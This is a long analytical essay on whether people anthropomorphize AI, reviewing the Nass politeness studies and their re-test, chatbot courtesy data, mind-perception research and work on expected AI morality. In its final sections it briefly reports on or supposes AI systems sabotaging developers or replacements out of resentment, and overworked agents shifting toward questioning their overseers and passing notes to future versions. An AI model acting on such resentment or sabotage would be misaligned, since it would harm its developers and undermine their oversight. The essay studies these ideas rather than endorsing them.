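Yudkowsky's claim is about machines, so the most direct evidence for it would come from people using real ones. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, had been collecting such evidence since the early 1990s. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) draws on 35 studies to argue that people follow social rules with computers and television even though they think it unreasonable to do so. The book came out in the same year as the God paper, but Yudkowsky relied on the God paper alone.

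### Rating a computer to its face

The best-known of these studies tests whether people are polite to computers. If a mayor asks you how he is doing, you will probably say he is doing well, but if a pollster asks you about him, you may be more candid. Reeves and Nass predicted that people would likewise rate a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did.

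Twenty-two people took a lesson from a black NeXT computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented 20 facts about Americans, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked how much the person already knew about each. It then gave a test, marked it, and displayed a message saying it had done a great job as a tutor. Everyone got the same facts and the same test. Half of the people then used the same computer to rate its performance on 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly". The other half rated the first computer on the same adjectives, but used a second computer across the room.

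The people who stayed at the tutoring computer rated it higher on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, which Reeves and Nass took as a further sign of politeness because polite answers tend to be more alike than honest ones. When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant said confidently that they had not been polite to a computer and never would be. Reeves and Nass got the same pattern when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and again when the computers spoke. In the journal version, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported that the text and voice experiments each had 30 participants, divided among three conditions.

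This looks like the gap that Barrett and Keil found, with a real machine in place of God. It differs slightly because the participants denied something about their own behavior, and Reeves and Nass don't report asking them what computers are like, so we have to infer their professed concept. That inference seems safe, because they all used computers every day and many of them could program. Reeves and Nass chose them for this reason, as the people least likely to think a computer has feelings.

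Reeves and Nass considered whether the participants were really being polite to the programmer. None of them said they had thought about a programmer, and those who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so a wish to spare that person's feelings should have raised the ratings of both machines. This is a good answer, but their answer to the suggestion that people were playing along with a pretence is weaker. They dismiss it because no participant mentioned pretending. Elsewhere in the book, they argue that people can't report why they respond to computers as they do, so the participants' silence proves little.

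The tutoring computer had just displayed praise of itself, and people who stayed in front of that screen may have had the praise fresher in mind. That could have led them to give higher marks even if they weren't trying to be polite.

Reeves and Nass write that the computers "got the same treatment that people would get", but nobody in the experiment rated a human tutor. Shechtman and Horowitz later made the comparison directly. They had people type to a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those people did much more to build a relationship than the people who knew it was a program. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) similarly found that people worked harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they took to be human. In both studies, what people consciously believed about their partner changed how they behaved, so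 the social response Nass found must be weaker than the response to a human being, or at least less complete.

### The re-test

Nobody repeated the politeness experiment directly for almost thirty years, until Heyselaar (2023) did so in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. (CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is Nass's name for his theory.) The study tested 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, with an average age of 22.7. The 20 facts, the test and the computer's praise of itself all came from the original scripts, and the computer again called itself "this computer", never "I". Seventy-four people rated the computer on the machine they had just used, and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

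| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, original experiment | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, re-test | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Variation in ratings, original experiment | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Variation in ratings, re-test | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The effect did not appear in the new data. In the original experiment, with ten people in each of these groups, the ratings differed by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a study of politeness. The new data are compatible with a true effect of at most about a third of a standard deviation.

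Heyselaar concludes that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new to them. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, and a computer that taught them and commented on its own performance was a novelty. But Heyselaar supports this with evidence that people rate new technology more favourably at first. That would have raised the ratings on both computers in the original experiment, so it doesn't explain why people gave higher ratings on one than on the other.

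Heyselaar also mentions another explanation, that people now assume all computers share data through the cloud. If so, the participants in the next room may have felt they were still answering to the tutor and been polite there too. The ratings fit this explanation surprisingly well. Both groups in the re-test gave about the same rating as the polite group in the original experiment, and their answers varied almost as little. But the comparison isn't sound, because the two experiments tested different machines on students in different countries, thirty years apart. The participants may also have rated the tutor 5.7 because they thought it was good. A paper questionnaire would have helped to settle this, because few people would expect the computer to see what they wrote on it. Heyselaar left that condition out because people may answer differently on paper.

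A follow-up preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in people aged 18 to 29 but found one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, who are roughly the same generation as Nass's original students. The preprint attributes the difference to younger people having grown used to social cues from computers. Younger people may also be more likely to assume that computers share data, so this result doesn't rule out the cloud explanation. It does make it less likely that the original finding was a fluke of small samples.

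Heyselaar misquotes an important point in Reeves and Nass, who write that people can treat a computer as a mere tool, but that doing so takes effort and tends not to happen when people are tired or distracted. Heyselaar inserts the word "anthropomorphic", which makes the *human-like* response the one that takes effort. The original is much closer to Yudkowsky's claim, because it means that people go back to treating the machine as a person whenever they stop concentrating. The young adults in the re-test don't support the original version, since they showed no sign of doing this even though nobody had told them to be on their guard.

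### Manners without a picture

Even if the politeness effect was real in the 1990s, it shows how people behaved, while step 4 of Yudkowsky's argument is about how they *picture* an AI.

In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract for a talk at Stanford, Nass (1992) wrote that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism". Four years later, Reeves and Nass said that anthropomorphism is rare and isn't the reason people respond to machines as if they were human, but by then they had narrowed the word to mean a mistaken belief that an object is human. Yudkowsky uses it more broadly, to include assumptions that people don't know they are making, so the change of wording doesn't weaken his argument.

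In 2000, Nass and Moon described politeness and reciprocity as "overlearned" social behaviors, which people have practised so much that they do them without thinking. Someone who says sorry after bumping into a chair hasn't imagined that the chair is hurt. If people rate a computer kindly for the same sort of reason, they aren't relying on a human-like concept of it, and may not be relying on any concept of it at all. Their ratings would then not be evidence that they imagine the computer as human-like. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related idea, "sociomorphing", in which people respond socially to things that they don't anthropomorphize.

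The media company Future surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and Britons in December 2024. According to Mein-MMO's *70% of users say ‘Hello’ and ‘Please’ to ChatGPT*, 82% of the American users who were polite to AI and 83% of the British ones said that saying "please" and "thank you" is simply normal, whether to a human or an AI. In Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, the psychologist Sherry Turkle calls politeness to AI a sign of respect for oneself, not for the machine. Some people in the survey said they were polite because they feared the consequences of being rude. Their reason does involve expecting the machine to remember a slight and care about it, as a human would, but they state that expectation openly.

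Habit alone can't explain why people respond to some machines as if they were human, because they don't respond to kettles that way. Something about the machine must trigger the habit, most likely its use of language. *LLMorphism* (2026), which cites both the God study and Nass and Moon, points out that for most of history only humans produced open-ended, meaningful language. People may therefore treat anything that talks fluently as though it had a mind. This account doesn't establish whether they imagine that the machine has a mind or only act as if it did.

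### Chatbots and "please"

A desktop computer that prints "this computer performed extremely well" is a poor stand-in for a modern chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that Nass's theory may apply to chatbots despite Heyselaar's result, because chatbots are still new and give much stronger social cues.

People show little courtesy in recorded conversations with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 such conversations by the user's tone. In 81.5% of them the user was blunt, which meant giving terse commands with no softening language. The user was neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. The way people address chatbots may still be changing. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) suggests that it has changed since chatbots came into wide use, partly because users have grown accustomed to them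 and partly because of public arguments over whether being polite to them has any point.

Most people say they are polite to AI, but in most conversations they aren't. Tom's Guide's *Here's what really happens when you don't say 'thank you' to ChatGPT* cites a Future survey of 510 Americans and 518 Britons in which more than 55% said they were consistently polite to AI. In the 1990s, by contrast, people said they would never be polite to a computer, but then were.

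This comparison has several weaknesses. The people in the survey aren't the ones in the logs, and someone who gives a chatbot forty coding instructions a day counts forty times in the logs but only once in the survey. Typing "please" is also a deliberate act, whereas Nass measured an unconscious tendency to rate generously. Somebody who gives a chatbot bare orders might still rate it kindly when it asks for the rating. But if people automatically treated anything that talks as a person, more than 6% of their conversations with chatbots would probably be polite.

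People become less polite to an AI even within a single session. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 1,684 people, conducted between May and July 2024, in which users' politeness declined faster with an AI than with a human. Giving the AI a human-like face slowed the decline. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites the same pattern, along with earlier work in which people softened their requests to human partners but took a more direct and authoritative tone with AI. These results roughly fit the idea that people start with their usual manners and drop them once they notice that politeness makes no difference. They would also fit the idea that people at first imagine the AI as human-like and do so less as they use it. Counting polite words can't distinguish between these explanations.

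Consideration for others doesn't transfer fully to robots either. *One size fits all* adapted a psychological task that measures how considerate people are to one another for use with robots. Participants treated the robots less considerately than people treat humans, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit robots.

### Measuring both in the same people

To show that people have two conflicting concepts of a machine, researchers need to record what each person says about it and also measure indirectly how the same person thinks of it. Recent studies of chatbots rarely do both. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people took part in more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and a show of understanding made people see the chatbots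 as more human-like, but competence didn't. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the way a chatbot is introduced also affects how people see it. Both results are based on what people say about chatbots when asked, so they describe only the concept people profess.

People usually don't describe AI as very human-like. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how people judge apologies from chatbots, only about 3% of participants described chatbots as somewhat human-like when commenting in their own words.

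*No Universal Courtesy* also describes a small experiment in which 25 people used ChatGPT by text or by voice, and the researchers measured both how conscious it seemed to them and how polite they were to it. With voice, people rated it as more conscious and used more polite language. If Yudkowsky's claim is right, some people will give the machine a low score for consciousness and still treat it as if it were conscious. An average for 25 people can't show how many of them did that, and people may also be more polite when speaking than when typing, whoever is listening.

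People who thought of a chatbot as a program also tended to treat it as one, at least by their own account, in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025). Participants decided whether to help a chatbot and explained why. Twenty-eight said they had helped out of empathy, and 21 said they were willing to help because the chatbot seemed sad. Those who didn't want to comfort it mostly said that it was just a program without real emotions.

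A participant in *Polite But Boring* (2026), a study of chatbots that comment on people's choices, said, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". This person knows the chatbot is a machine but still responds to it as if it were human, which is very close to what Yudkowsky describes. Unlike the people in the God study, though, this participant noticed the conflict, and someone who notices a feeling like this can discount it when making a forecast.

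*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method closer to Barrett and Keil's. After talking to a chatbot, people write at least three sentences about their impression of it and separately answer direct questions about how human-like it is. The description is the indirect measure, because someone who would deny that a chatbot has feelings might still write that it was eager to help. It is less indirect than Barrett and Keil's story task, since people know they are describing the chatbot and can choose their words carefully.

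### The nearest thing to a story about a machine

Nobody appears to have published a version of the story-recall task with a present-day AI system as the main character. The closest experiment is an older one with robots, which drew on Barrett and Keil's paper. People saw a photograph and read transcripts of a health interview conducted by either a robot or a human. The interviewer was polite in half the transcripts and impolite in the rest. Participants then summarized the interviews in their own words and marked adjectives about the interviewer as true or false. Later they completed a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings.

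Participants anthropomorphized the robot substantially in their summaries and true-or-false answers, but only minimally in the survey. This shows a gap between the concept people profess and the one they use, in the same people and with a machine. It is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim than the politeness experiment, because a summary partly shows how a reader understood the robot. It is also better in one respect than the Uncomp experiment, because nobody in that experiment retold a story.

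Westh's complaint about the God stories applies here too, though. If a robot's lines are rude, a reader who calls the robot rude may only be describing the lines. The two measures also covered different things. A person can consistently say that a robot was impolite on one occasion and that robots have no moods. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the difference between the questions rather than from two concepts of a robot.

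In the later survey, people who had read the robot's interviews also attributed more human qualities to robots than people who had read the human's interviews. Reading the robot's interviews had moved their stated beliefs closer to what their summaries implied. Heyselaar's theory predicts the opposite, that people stop responding to machines socially as they get used to them. Both could be true at different stages, since reading a few pages of transcript is different from using a machine for years.

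Without the God studies, step 4 would still have some support, but only in its weaker form. The robot experiment suggests that people who deny that a machine has feelings can still describe it in human terms. The politeness experiment adds less support than it once seemed to, because the effect has disappeared among young adults and may never have involved a picture of the machine. The comparisons between human and artificial partners count against any stronger version, since people behaved quite differently once they believed they were dealing with a program. In all of these studies, people responded to a machine in front of them or to a transcript of one. None of them had to predict what a machine would do next, which is the task Yudkowsky was worried about.

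## Does an error about attention and place show an error about motives?

The seven human limits in Barrett and Keil's recall items all concern place, the senses or how much God can do at once. The study did not measure what students thought God or Uncomp wanted. The errors that worry Yudkowsky are about feelings and motives, from Agent Smith's disgust to the researchers' unfounded belief that their AI will be friendly. The fifth step of his argument, that human assumptions distort forecasts of what an AI will want and do, depends on some link between assuming human limits and assuming human motives.

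A person can easily make one error without the other. Someone who knows that a chatbot is talking to thousands of people at once may still think an insult would hurt it. Someone else may picture a computer as a box under a desk that finishes one job before starting the next, but not expect it to have feelings.

### Seven limits and no motives

The God stories could hardly have revealed an error about motives, because they explicitly describe God as having them. God enjoys the smell of a dinner, comforts a lost woman and is pleased by a girl's kindness to a bird. The recall list for the bird story includes the statement that God gave the girl a happy feeling. This was a base item with "yes" as the correct answer, so students who pictured God as warm-hearted were not marked wrong for it.

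Earlier psychologists had studied how people imagine God's personality, and had reported, for example, that people with higher self-esteem tend to have a more loving image of God. Barrett and Keil took it as fairly easy to accept that people give God a human-like personality, so they asked whether "more fundamental anthropomorphism", such as human limits on attention and place, lay underneath. Yudkowsky needs the reverse inference, from human-like limits to a human-like personality.

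Their explanation of the mistakes also leaves out motives. They suggest that people may fit God into two basic sets of expectations. One is that physical objects stay in one piece and are in one place at a time. The other is that minds have a narrow window of attention and work through one thing at a time. Expectations about objects don't include motives, so a student's belief that God "had already left" the cave doesn't show what the student thinks God wants.

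People can also expect goodness from a being they hardly picture as human. *Good Gods Almighty* (2019), a statistical analysis of ideas about superhuman beings from 20 countries, found that less human-like gods were more likely to be regarded as morally good. The study compares gods rather than individual believers' mistakes, but it suggests that someone could answer all 22 God items correctly and still assume that a powerful being means well.

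A few of the retellings contain something like the error Yudkowsky describes. In a story set on a road in Australia, the narrator calls a rock "beautiful and interesting" but says only that God was looking at it. One person wrote that God admired the rock, admired the cattle that trampled over it, and afterwards thought the dusty rock was beautiful. Another also wrote that God admired the rock. These writers turned the narrator's opinion of the rock into God's, much as the pulp artist gave the monster a human view of the woman. Barrett and Keil print both excerpts, but their summary of the findings lists only limits on God. The excerpts are weak evidence in any case, because looking at a beautiful rock suggests admiring it, and a God who admires creation is orthodox, since in Genesis God looks at the world and finds it good.

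### Benevolent and psychopathic machines

Other writers applied the chapter to motives anyway. Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, cites it in *Satori Before Singularity* when he argues that fiction and the popular media usually portray advanced AI as one of two "anthropocentric stereotypes". The benevolent AI acts in humanity's best interests and creates successors that do the same. The psychopathic AI is ruthlessly self-centred, looks down on humans and competes with them for resources. Shanahan thinks both draw heavily on the values of modern Western society. He doesn't mention the God experiments, and his point doesn't depend on them.

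The psychopath is only partly a human stereotype. Contempt for inferiors is a human attitude, but an AI could compete for resources without any human emotion, because more resources would help it achieve almost any goal. The web companion to *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that is probably indifferent to people and kills them as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. So someone who forecasts conflict between humans and machines may sound like they are anthropomorphizing when they aren't.

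Shanahan calls Yudkowsky's warning "pertinent", but thinks it is less necessary if only certain kinds of mechanism can produce sophisticated thought. He suggests that open-ended creativity may require an enormous number of parallel processes that combine into a whole with a single purpose. It would be natural to say that such a system could suffer, and if it could reflect on its suffering, it might aspire to be free of it. He ends up imagining an AI with no sense of a separate self, rather like an enlightened Buddhist, which may therefore have no motive to copy or improve itself.

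Assuming that an AI would wish to be free of suffering could be as human a projection as assuming it would feel Agent Smith's disgust. Shanahan raises this possibility himself and admits that the danger of anthropomorphism remains. Barrett and Keil could check each answer about God's location against the text of a story, but nobody can check claims about a future AI's motives in this way.

### One habit behind both errors

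The best case for the fifth step is that a single habit produces both errors. Yudkowsky thinks people predict other minds by putting themselves in the other's place. Anyone who does this attributes to the other mind not only a body in one place and a narrow focus of attention, but also a dislike of being insulted. Questions about attention would then be a convenient way to detect the habit, even though nobody worries about attention for its own sake.

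Psychologists of religion have proposed similar mechanisms. Barlev and colleagues describe a suggestion that people first form ideas of extraordinary beings by borrowing their concept of a person. Shaman and colleagues say that anthropomorphic bias leads people to reason from their concept of "human" or "agent" instead of from direct evidence about the thing. Barrett and Keil mention a theory that people fill in God's unknown properties by analogy with human ones.

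If the analogy theory is right, people should rely most on analogies to humans where they know least. A forecaster can find out how many conversations a chatbot holds at once, but not what a future AI will want. So the error about motives could be worse than the error about attention and place.

An error about attention and place shows an error about motives only if people borrow the concept of a person more or less whole. If they borrow only parts of it, a mistake about attention is weak evidence of mistakes about motives. People do seem to be selective about God, since *Attributes of God* (2016), by Shtulman and Lindeman, found that they attribute psychological properties to God more readily than bodily ones.

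### Which human traits people give a machine

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested this with a wider range of characters. Respondents saw photographs and short descriptions of the characters and compared them in pairs on mental capacities such as feeling pain. According to Bower's *Two dimensions of mind perception*, the characters included a frog, a chimpanzee, a baby, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot.

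The answers varied along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to do things, such as plan, remember, communicate and control one's own behavior. Experience is the capacity to feel things, such as pain, pleasure, fear and hunger.

| Character | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human | High | High |
| God | High | Low |
| Robot | Moderate | Low |
| Dog | Low | High |

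Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) reports that this finding overturned the traditional view that people place all minds on a single scale. The finding also counts against the idea that people give a machine a complete human mind. When asked directly, they gave the robot some ability to plan but very little ability to feel, and so hardly any capacity for disgust like Agent Smith's.

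Friendliness is harder to place, because someone who says that a robot can plan hasn't said what its goals would be. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes a later model by the psychologist Bertram Malle with three dimensions, one of which covers social and moral capacities. The researchers whose abstract Bownds (2017) reprints also prefer three dimensions (body, heart and mind). They argue that the 2007 scheme may capture how people tell different beings apart, but not how people divide up mental life. The 2007 scheme would count both hunger and resentment as experience, yet someone could deny that a machine gets hungry and still expect it to resent its owners.

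Research on newer AI systems has produced similar results. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that people see some mind in AI, but less experience than agency. In one comparison, people rated each AI as having more agency than a human fetus but less than a frog, and less experience than the fetus. People also rated ChatGPT higher in agency than in experience, and both ratings rose after they saw its responses to three brief prompts. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people attribute more emotional capacities to social robots than to robots with economic roles, but not more cognitive capacities.

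Yudkowsky could reply that direct questions are the wrong test, since students also denied God's limits when asked directly. Some of the evidence in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* supports this reply. People tend to attribute mental capacities to machines as a shortcut for explaining what the machines do, especially when they have a lot to think about. And most indirect measures of whether people see a mind in a robot give different results from asking them directly.

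In the Sally-Anne test, one of these measures, Sally puts a toy somewhere, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and people predict where Sally will look for it. However, indirect measures of whether people see feelings in machines have agreed with their direct answers. If that result holds up, people who say that machines have no feelings mostly mean it, and the gap Barrett and Keil found for attention and place may not extend to emotions such as disgust.

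### Smarter, and therefore kinder?

Yudkowsky worries most that people will mistakenly believe an AI will be friendly. Myers and Everett tested something close to this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), published in the journal *Experimental Philosophy*. They ran nine preregistered studies, with about 3,900 mainly British participants in total, on whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

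Many AI safety researchers think a more intelligent AI need not be more moral, because a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. This claim is called the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong defends it with the example of a chess computer, which he suggests would not start feeding the hungry however good it became at chess.

In Study 1a, 695 people read about either an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some were told that experts had rated the character's intelligence as either extremely high or very low, while the rest read about high or low morality instead. People expected the more intelligent characters to be more moral, whether they were reading about Tom or OmegaAI.

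Study 1b, with 739 people, described a character whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman, through a pill for Tom and a breakthrough in machine learning for OmegaAI. The published coefficients imply that morality ratings on a seven-point scale rose by about 1.1 points for OmegaAI but only 0.2 for Tom.

These ratings could just mean that people expect a clever machine to *know* more about right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covers understanding moral norms, predicting whether actions will have good or bad outcomes, and explaining moral judgments. Motivation covers wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are.

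The table shows how ratings changed after the boost in intelligence in Study 2b, which had 362 participants. The figures are sums of the published coefficients, with Tom as the baseline.

| Change on a seven-point scale | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.51 | +2.41 |
| Moral motivation | +1.75 | +0.84 |
| Trustworthiness | +2.04 | +0.19 |
| Danger | –0.38 | +0.54 |

People who imagine a more intelligent AI expect it to be more moral, and to care more as well as know more. In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how much the boost in intelligence would change the character. Participants expected moral motivation to rise by about 0.9 of a standard deviation for both Tom and OmegaAI.

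This is a more direct test of Yudkowsky's worry than story recall, because participants had to say what a more capable machine would care about. It also doesn't depend on a hidden concept that conflicts with what people profess, since participants in Study 3 said openly that greater intelligence would make an AI more caring. If they are wrong, the error is in their conscious belief, so the fifth step could be true even if the fourth were false.

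However, the participants didn't consistently feel safer. In Study 3 they expected the smarter AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four and less dangerous in two, with no clear effect in the other three. The drop in Study 2b was so weak that the data fit no change about equally well. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the builders fail to see the danger because they expect a friendly machine, whereas most of these participants expected a smarter machine to be kinder without thinking it less dangerous.

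It is also unclear whether anthropomorphism explains the results. Myers and Everett consider whether people believe clever humans tend to be good and apply the same rule to machines. They think this is hard to reconcile with the larger effects for AI, since people shouldn't apply a rule about humans more strongly to a machine. But the larger effects on morality came from Studies 1b and 2b, in which each person rated the character before and after the change. In Study 2a, where separate groups read about high and low intelligence, the effect on moral motivation did not differ significantly between Tom and OmegaAI.

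Anthropomorphism might even explain a larger effect for AI. A very stupid AI may not seem like a person, and making it brilliant may lead people to think of it as one.

There are other explanations. People may assume that the developers of a powerful AI would make sure it behaved well, although the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. Or they may associate intelligence with good qualities in general. Muehlhauser and Helm had already warned of this association in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), citing research in which people linked intelligence with being careful and correct, and not with being dishonest or unreliable.

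Myers and Everett reject a simple halo effect of this kind, partly because increasing morality raised ratings of intelligence more than increasing intelligence raised ratings of morality. Their coefficients show this difference only for Tom. For OmegaAI, the two effects were about the same size (1.0 and 1.1 points).

One of the three questions about moral motivation is also doubtful, because it is partly about how "unbiased and impartial" the character is. Many people would expect a pocket calculator to be unbiased and impartial, so a high rating could reflect mechanomorphism instead of a belief that the machine cares about anyone.

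### A recall task about motives

Researchers could get much of the missing evidence about motives by keeping Barrett and Keil's method and changing what the false statements add to the stories. The main character would be an AI system. In one story, it might run a railway's timetable. The company announces that a newer system will take over on Friday, and on Thursday the old system sends the new one all the records.

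One false statement would add a human limit, such as "The AI stopped working on the timetable while it sent the records." Another would add a human motive, such as "The AI was hurt that the company was replacing it." Each participant would get separate scores for limits and motives, and the correlation between the scores would show whether people who make one error tend to make the other. With about 200 people, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .2.

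The false statements should include kind motives ("The AI was glad to help the new system"), because misplaced trust is central to Yudkowsky's scenario. They should avoid the word "wanted", since people say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer without imagining that it has desires. Some should give the AI a motive that hardly any human would have, such as sending the records to make the number of files even. If participants accepted these as often as they accepted hurt feelings, they would be agreeing with any explanation they were given.

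Other groups would read the same stories about a human clerk or an unfamiliar invented being. The clerk stories would show how often people add such motives to someone who might really have them, and the invented-being stories would help show how much the wording leads readers to add them. A week before reading, everyone would answer direct questions about whether AI systems have feelings, so that the researchers could compare the concept each person professes with the one they use when reading the stories.

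Participants should also predict what the AI will do next and explain why, since the fifth step is about forecasts. If people who said AI has no feelings still remembered the railway system as hurt, and then predicted that it would sabotage its replacement out of spite, that would be strong evidence for the fifth step. If they remembered it as hurt but made the same predictions as everyone else, they would still be picturing the AI as human-like, but this would have little effect on their forecasts.

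## When is a human-like expectation of an AI a mistake?

Suppose researchers ran the recall task about the railway system, and most participants predicted that the old system would sabotage its replacement out of spite. That would show that people tend to expect human motives from an AI, but whether the prediction was wrong would depend on what the old system would actually do.

The God experiments avoided this problem because Barrett and Keil had a standard to compare the answers with. A student who said that God is everywhere, and then remembered God leaving a cave, had departed from their own account of God, whether or not God exists. For Uncomp, the standard was the description that the experimenter read aloud, which couldn't be wrong because Barrett and Keil had made Uncomp up. There is no such description of a future AI, and especially not of its motives.

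Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter fills this gap with mind design space, the idea that human minds take up only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. This premise is separate from the experiments, and it establishes less than he claims. It doesn't show which minds people will build, because AI developers don't choose minds at random. Similarly, nearly every possible string of a thousand letters is gibberish, but readers expect a new novel to make sense because novelists don't choose letters at random.

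Because the space of possible minds is so large, anyone who expects a human trait in an AI needs a reason to think that the way people made the AI would produce it. Without such a reason, the forecast is a mistake in reasoning even if it comes true, like a bet on red because of a dream. The laboratory studies can't show whether a forecaster has such a reason.

### The grinning chimpanzee

*Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, by the philosopher Mike Dacey (2016), treats anthropomorphism as a way of thinking and leaves open whether it leads to error. In his account, people unconsciously interpret animals' behavior as they do human behavior. This rough shortcut sometimes works, and only testing can show when it fails and in which direction.

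His main example is a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee, on his way to the capsule that would carry him into space. Ham is grinning, and most people think he looks excited or proud. But in chimpanzees this expression is a "fear grin", and fear is the more likely reaction for an animal in that situation. Ham still looks happy even to people who know this. People are wrong about which feeling he has. This differs from the usual warning that anthropomorphism makes people overestimate animals' intelligence, because fear takes no less intelligence than happiness.

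Many psychologists who study animals guard against anthropomorphism with Morgan's Canon, the rule of preferring the simplest mental process that predicts the behavior. Dacey wants to abandon it because it corrects only away from human-like interpretations, which creates an error when such an interpretation was right. It also doesn't help with Ham. Yudkowsky's claim that the size of mind design space "outlaws" anthropomorphism has a similar weakness if readers use it as a rule for forecasting, because an AI will sometimes have the human trait they predicted it would lack.

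Dacey cites Barrett and Keil's study as evidence of the tendency, but he calls the mistakes errors only "by the subjects' own lights". He also doubts that expertise or knowing about the bias is enough to prevent it, citing research on racial bias. In one test, people briefly see a face and then say whether an object is a tool or a weapon. Those who had heard about racial bias and been told to "avoid race" made more biased mistakes than those who had no instructions. In another experiment, people planned to think a particular word whenever they saw a black face. The word "safe" reduced the bias, but "accurate" and "quick" did not.

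Dacey concludes that specific information that contradicts a stereotype works better than a general demand to be accurate. He doesn't mention Study 2 of the 1996 paper, but it fits this conclusion well. The descriptions of the super-agents seem to have helped readers much more than the instruction to think of God as radically different from a human. If the same is true of AI, a general warning against anthropomorphism won't help forecasters much. Dacey suggests checklists of known errors and alternative explanations, but says researchers still need to test them.

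### Would an overworked AI resent it?

Dacey writes only about animals, but his approach also works for forecasts about AI, such as the forecast that AIs will resent unpaid work and turn on humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that forecast on their If Anyone Builds It companion page for lack of a supporting argument, even though it would fit their own conclusion that advanced AI is dangerous.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish an AI assistant's character from the large language model that produces it. They write for Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the model, but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with a character in a novel. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. To predict what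 a character in a story will say, the model has to represent what that character believes and wants, so it learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it on conversations, rewarding the answers they prefer. This refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

On this theory, an AI could behave resentfully without feeling anything. If the Assistant believes people have forced it to do menial work, the model may portray it as holding a grudge, and the Assistant might then sabotage its developer. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

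Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* tested part of the forecast. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C", whose job was to summarize a technical document. In half the sessions, the manager soon accepted the summary. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. The sessions also varied in whether pay was equal, whether the manager was respectful, and whether low performers might be replaced. Afterwards, each AI answered questions about its political attitudes on a seven-point scale.

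After the repeated rejections, the AIs were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The change was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about a third of a point. Neither pay nor the manager's manners made a big difference. In a smaller follow-up, AIs that had done the grinding work wrote notes for future versions of themselves. AIs that read these notes shifted in the same direction, even though their own work was easy.

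Someone who imagined themselves in Worker C's place would have been right that the grinding work had an effect, though they would probably have overestimated it. They would have wrongly expected resentment about pay, since most people would resent earning less than a colleague because of a coin toss. We would expect this mix of right and wrong predictions from Dacey's account.

The experiment doesn't get close to AIs turning on humanity. Free Systems measured stated attitudes, and hadn't yet tested whether the AIs would shirk or sabotage their work. Some of the AIs' writing also showed that they knew they were in a study, so they may have been giving the answers that seemed to fit the situation. (Marks and colleagues would say that playing a discontented worker is exactly what they mean.)

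### The actress and the character

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* (If Anyone Builds It). They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. Doing this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at it, because she might confuse one drunk with another. In the same way, a model can learn to predict angry people without becoming angry. Humans often predict someone's anger by letting themselves feel a little of it, but a language model has no human brain to do this with, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect it to use the same method.

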